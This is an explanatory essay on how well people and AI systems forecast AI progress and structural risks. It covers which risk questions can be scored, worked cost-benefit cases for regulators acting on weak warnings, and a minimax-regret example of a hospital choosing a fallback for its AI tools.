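Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecasts, but not clearly better than extending the trend. Participants who did well on these questions also did not tend towards any particular view of long-term risk, so the results don't help us decide whose estimate of a distant catastrophe to believe.

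Later forecasts of AI progress were also too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In another survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had ended, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). But AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its participants' combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI revenue and too high on how much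 the public would care about AI.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, but FRI also acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more direct contest, in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin that could easily be chance.

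Questions about systemic risk are often harder than these because they concern what would happen if somebody acted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post that draws on conversations with FRI staff, AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier. Good forecasts of what follows an event may also be a poor guide to what the event causes. For example, hospitals that install a backup might have more outages afterward because those expecting trouble installed it first.

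Results for forecasting in general may not apply to structural risks from AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Which structural questions have a clear answer?

The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys include several questions about AI's wider effects. The table shows the median expert's answers from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

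| Question | Median expert forecast | Difficulty in scoring it |
|---|---|---|
| How much will victims report to the FBI in cybercrime losses in 2031? | $46 billion if AI progress is slow, $70 billion if it is rapid | Only one of the two conditions can come true |
| Will the US, UK or EU restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030? | 50% | Some restrictions come after release |
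| Will AI cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050? | 62% | People may disagree about the cause |
| Will most of the survey's panelists agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists? | 80% | The answer depends on panelists' opinions |

The question about releases nearly led to a dispute on June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, when the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The rule was clear, but a forecaster who had expected governments to intervene would have received no credit for being right in substance.

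The question "Will AI make hospitals fragile?" has no clear answer, but "Will an outage at one AI provider stop at least 20 hospitals from admitting patients for a day before 2030?" would have one if hospitals had to report such events. Numbers that change every year, such as the time firms need to switch providers in a test, would be even better to forecast, because forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Rare disasters teach them much less. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 3%, the first should see a 90% chance of ten years without a disaster and the second a 74% chance, so ten such years would hardly show who was right.

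### When is it worth acting on a weak warning?

Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should sometimes act before they have full evidence, because by the time they understand a fast-spreading risk it may be too late to contain it. Border closures, for instance, work best against a pandemic before the disease has spread. They think delay often multiplies the damage, while the burdens of acting early grow only linearly.

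Suppose a fault affects one firm today and the number of affected firms doubles each day. If regulators wait from day 3 to day 10 for better evidence, the number grows from 8 to 1,024. Suppose also that a restriction costs as much as the harm to 50 firms, and that regulators would impose it on day 10 anyway if the fault proved real. Acting on day 3 is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above about 5%. If the fault instead reaches one more firm each day, waiting adds only seven firms, and the chance would have to be above about 88%. The case for early action therefore depends on evidence that the harm spreads fast, which regulators may have long before they can estimate how likely the harm is.

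Greenwood and colleagues made a similar calculation for banking crises. They assumed that a crisis costs 150% of a year's output, that early action would reduce this by 30%, and that a false alarm would cost 2%. With these numbers, the best alarm is right about 31% of the time, averaged over strong and weak warnings. Acting would save 45% of a year's output if a warning were right and cost 2% if it were wrong, so even a warning with a 5% chance of being right would be worth acting on.

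Greenwood and colleagues say they have no rigorous estimate of the benefit of acting, which is the weakest part of this calculation. They also found that economies grew about normally after false alarms, which they take as a hint that false alarms do little economic harm. But this mostly shows what happens after a boom that doesn't end in a crisis, and a country that takes strong action against such a boom might do worse. Some apparent false alarms may also have been correct warnings, if regulators acted and prevented the crisis.

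False alarms about AI can do harm. A hospital that switches off a tool for finding tumors may miss some, and staff who have seen ten needless shutdowns may ignore the next warning. False alarms do less harm if the first response is mild and easy to reverse, such as delaying an update or requiring approval for payments. A needless switch to manual work can also give staff practice.

Kolt and colleagues also want responses to work at scale, since people can't manually check every firm or agent. They accept that automated oversight may be necessary despite its risks. Their remaining proposal is adaptive rules, which regulators revise as they learn more. They prefer open-ended standards to detailed triggers, because nobody can list every contingency. Open-ended standards leave room for surprises, but they also let a regulator or company keep postponing a costly decision. A possible compromise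 is to name in advance a few measurements that would trigger a review, without fixing the review's outcome. Adaptability doesn't guarantee more safety either. For example, President Trump revoked the US executive order on AI, one of the frameworks they examine, in January 2025.

### Choosing without probabilities

Planners face deep uncertainty when they can't agree on the probabilities or even the right model. They can still compare how each option would do in several possible futures. In the hypothetical example below, a hospital chooses a fallback. The numbers are total costs, and regret is how much more an option costs than the best choice for that future.

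| Option | No failure | Provider outage | Flaw in every model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Second provider | 10 | 15 | 110 | 70 |
| Trained staff | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

Trained staff have the lowest maximum regret, although they are the best choice in only one of the three futures. They cost less on average than no fallback if the chance of some failure is above 25%, so the hospital needs only a rough estimate of that chance to choose between the two. If the chance is clearly below 10%, having no fallback is the cheapest option on average, and choosing by regret alone would lead the hospital to spend too much.

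The comparison can include only futures that someone has thought of. Scenario exercises, in which people work through possible futures in detail, can add more. The columnist Tim Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, argues that much of their value comes from bringing experts and decision-makers together to think about the unexpected, a benefit they miss if they simply ask an AI system for a number. A hospital, for example, could have doctors, technicians and suppliers work through a month without its main AI model. They might find that the backup needs the same login service as that model, and they wouldn't have to agree on how likely such a month is.
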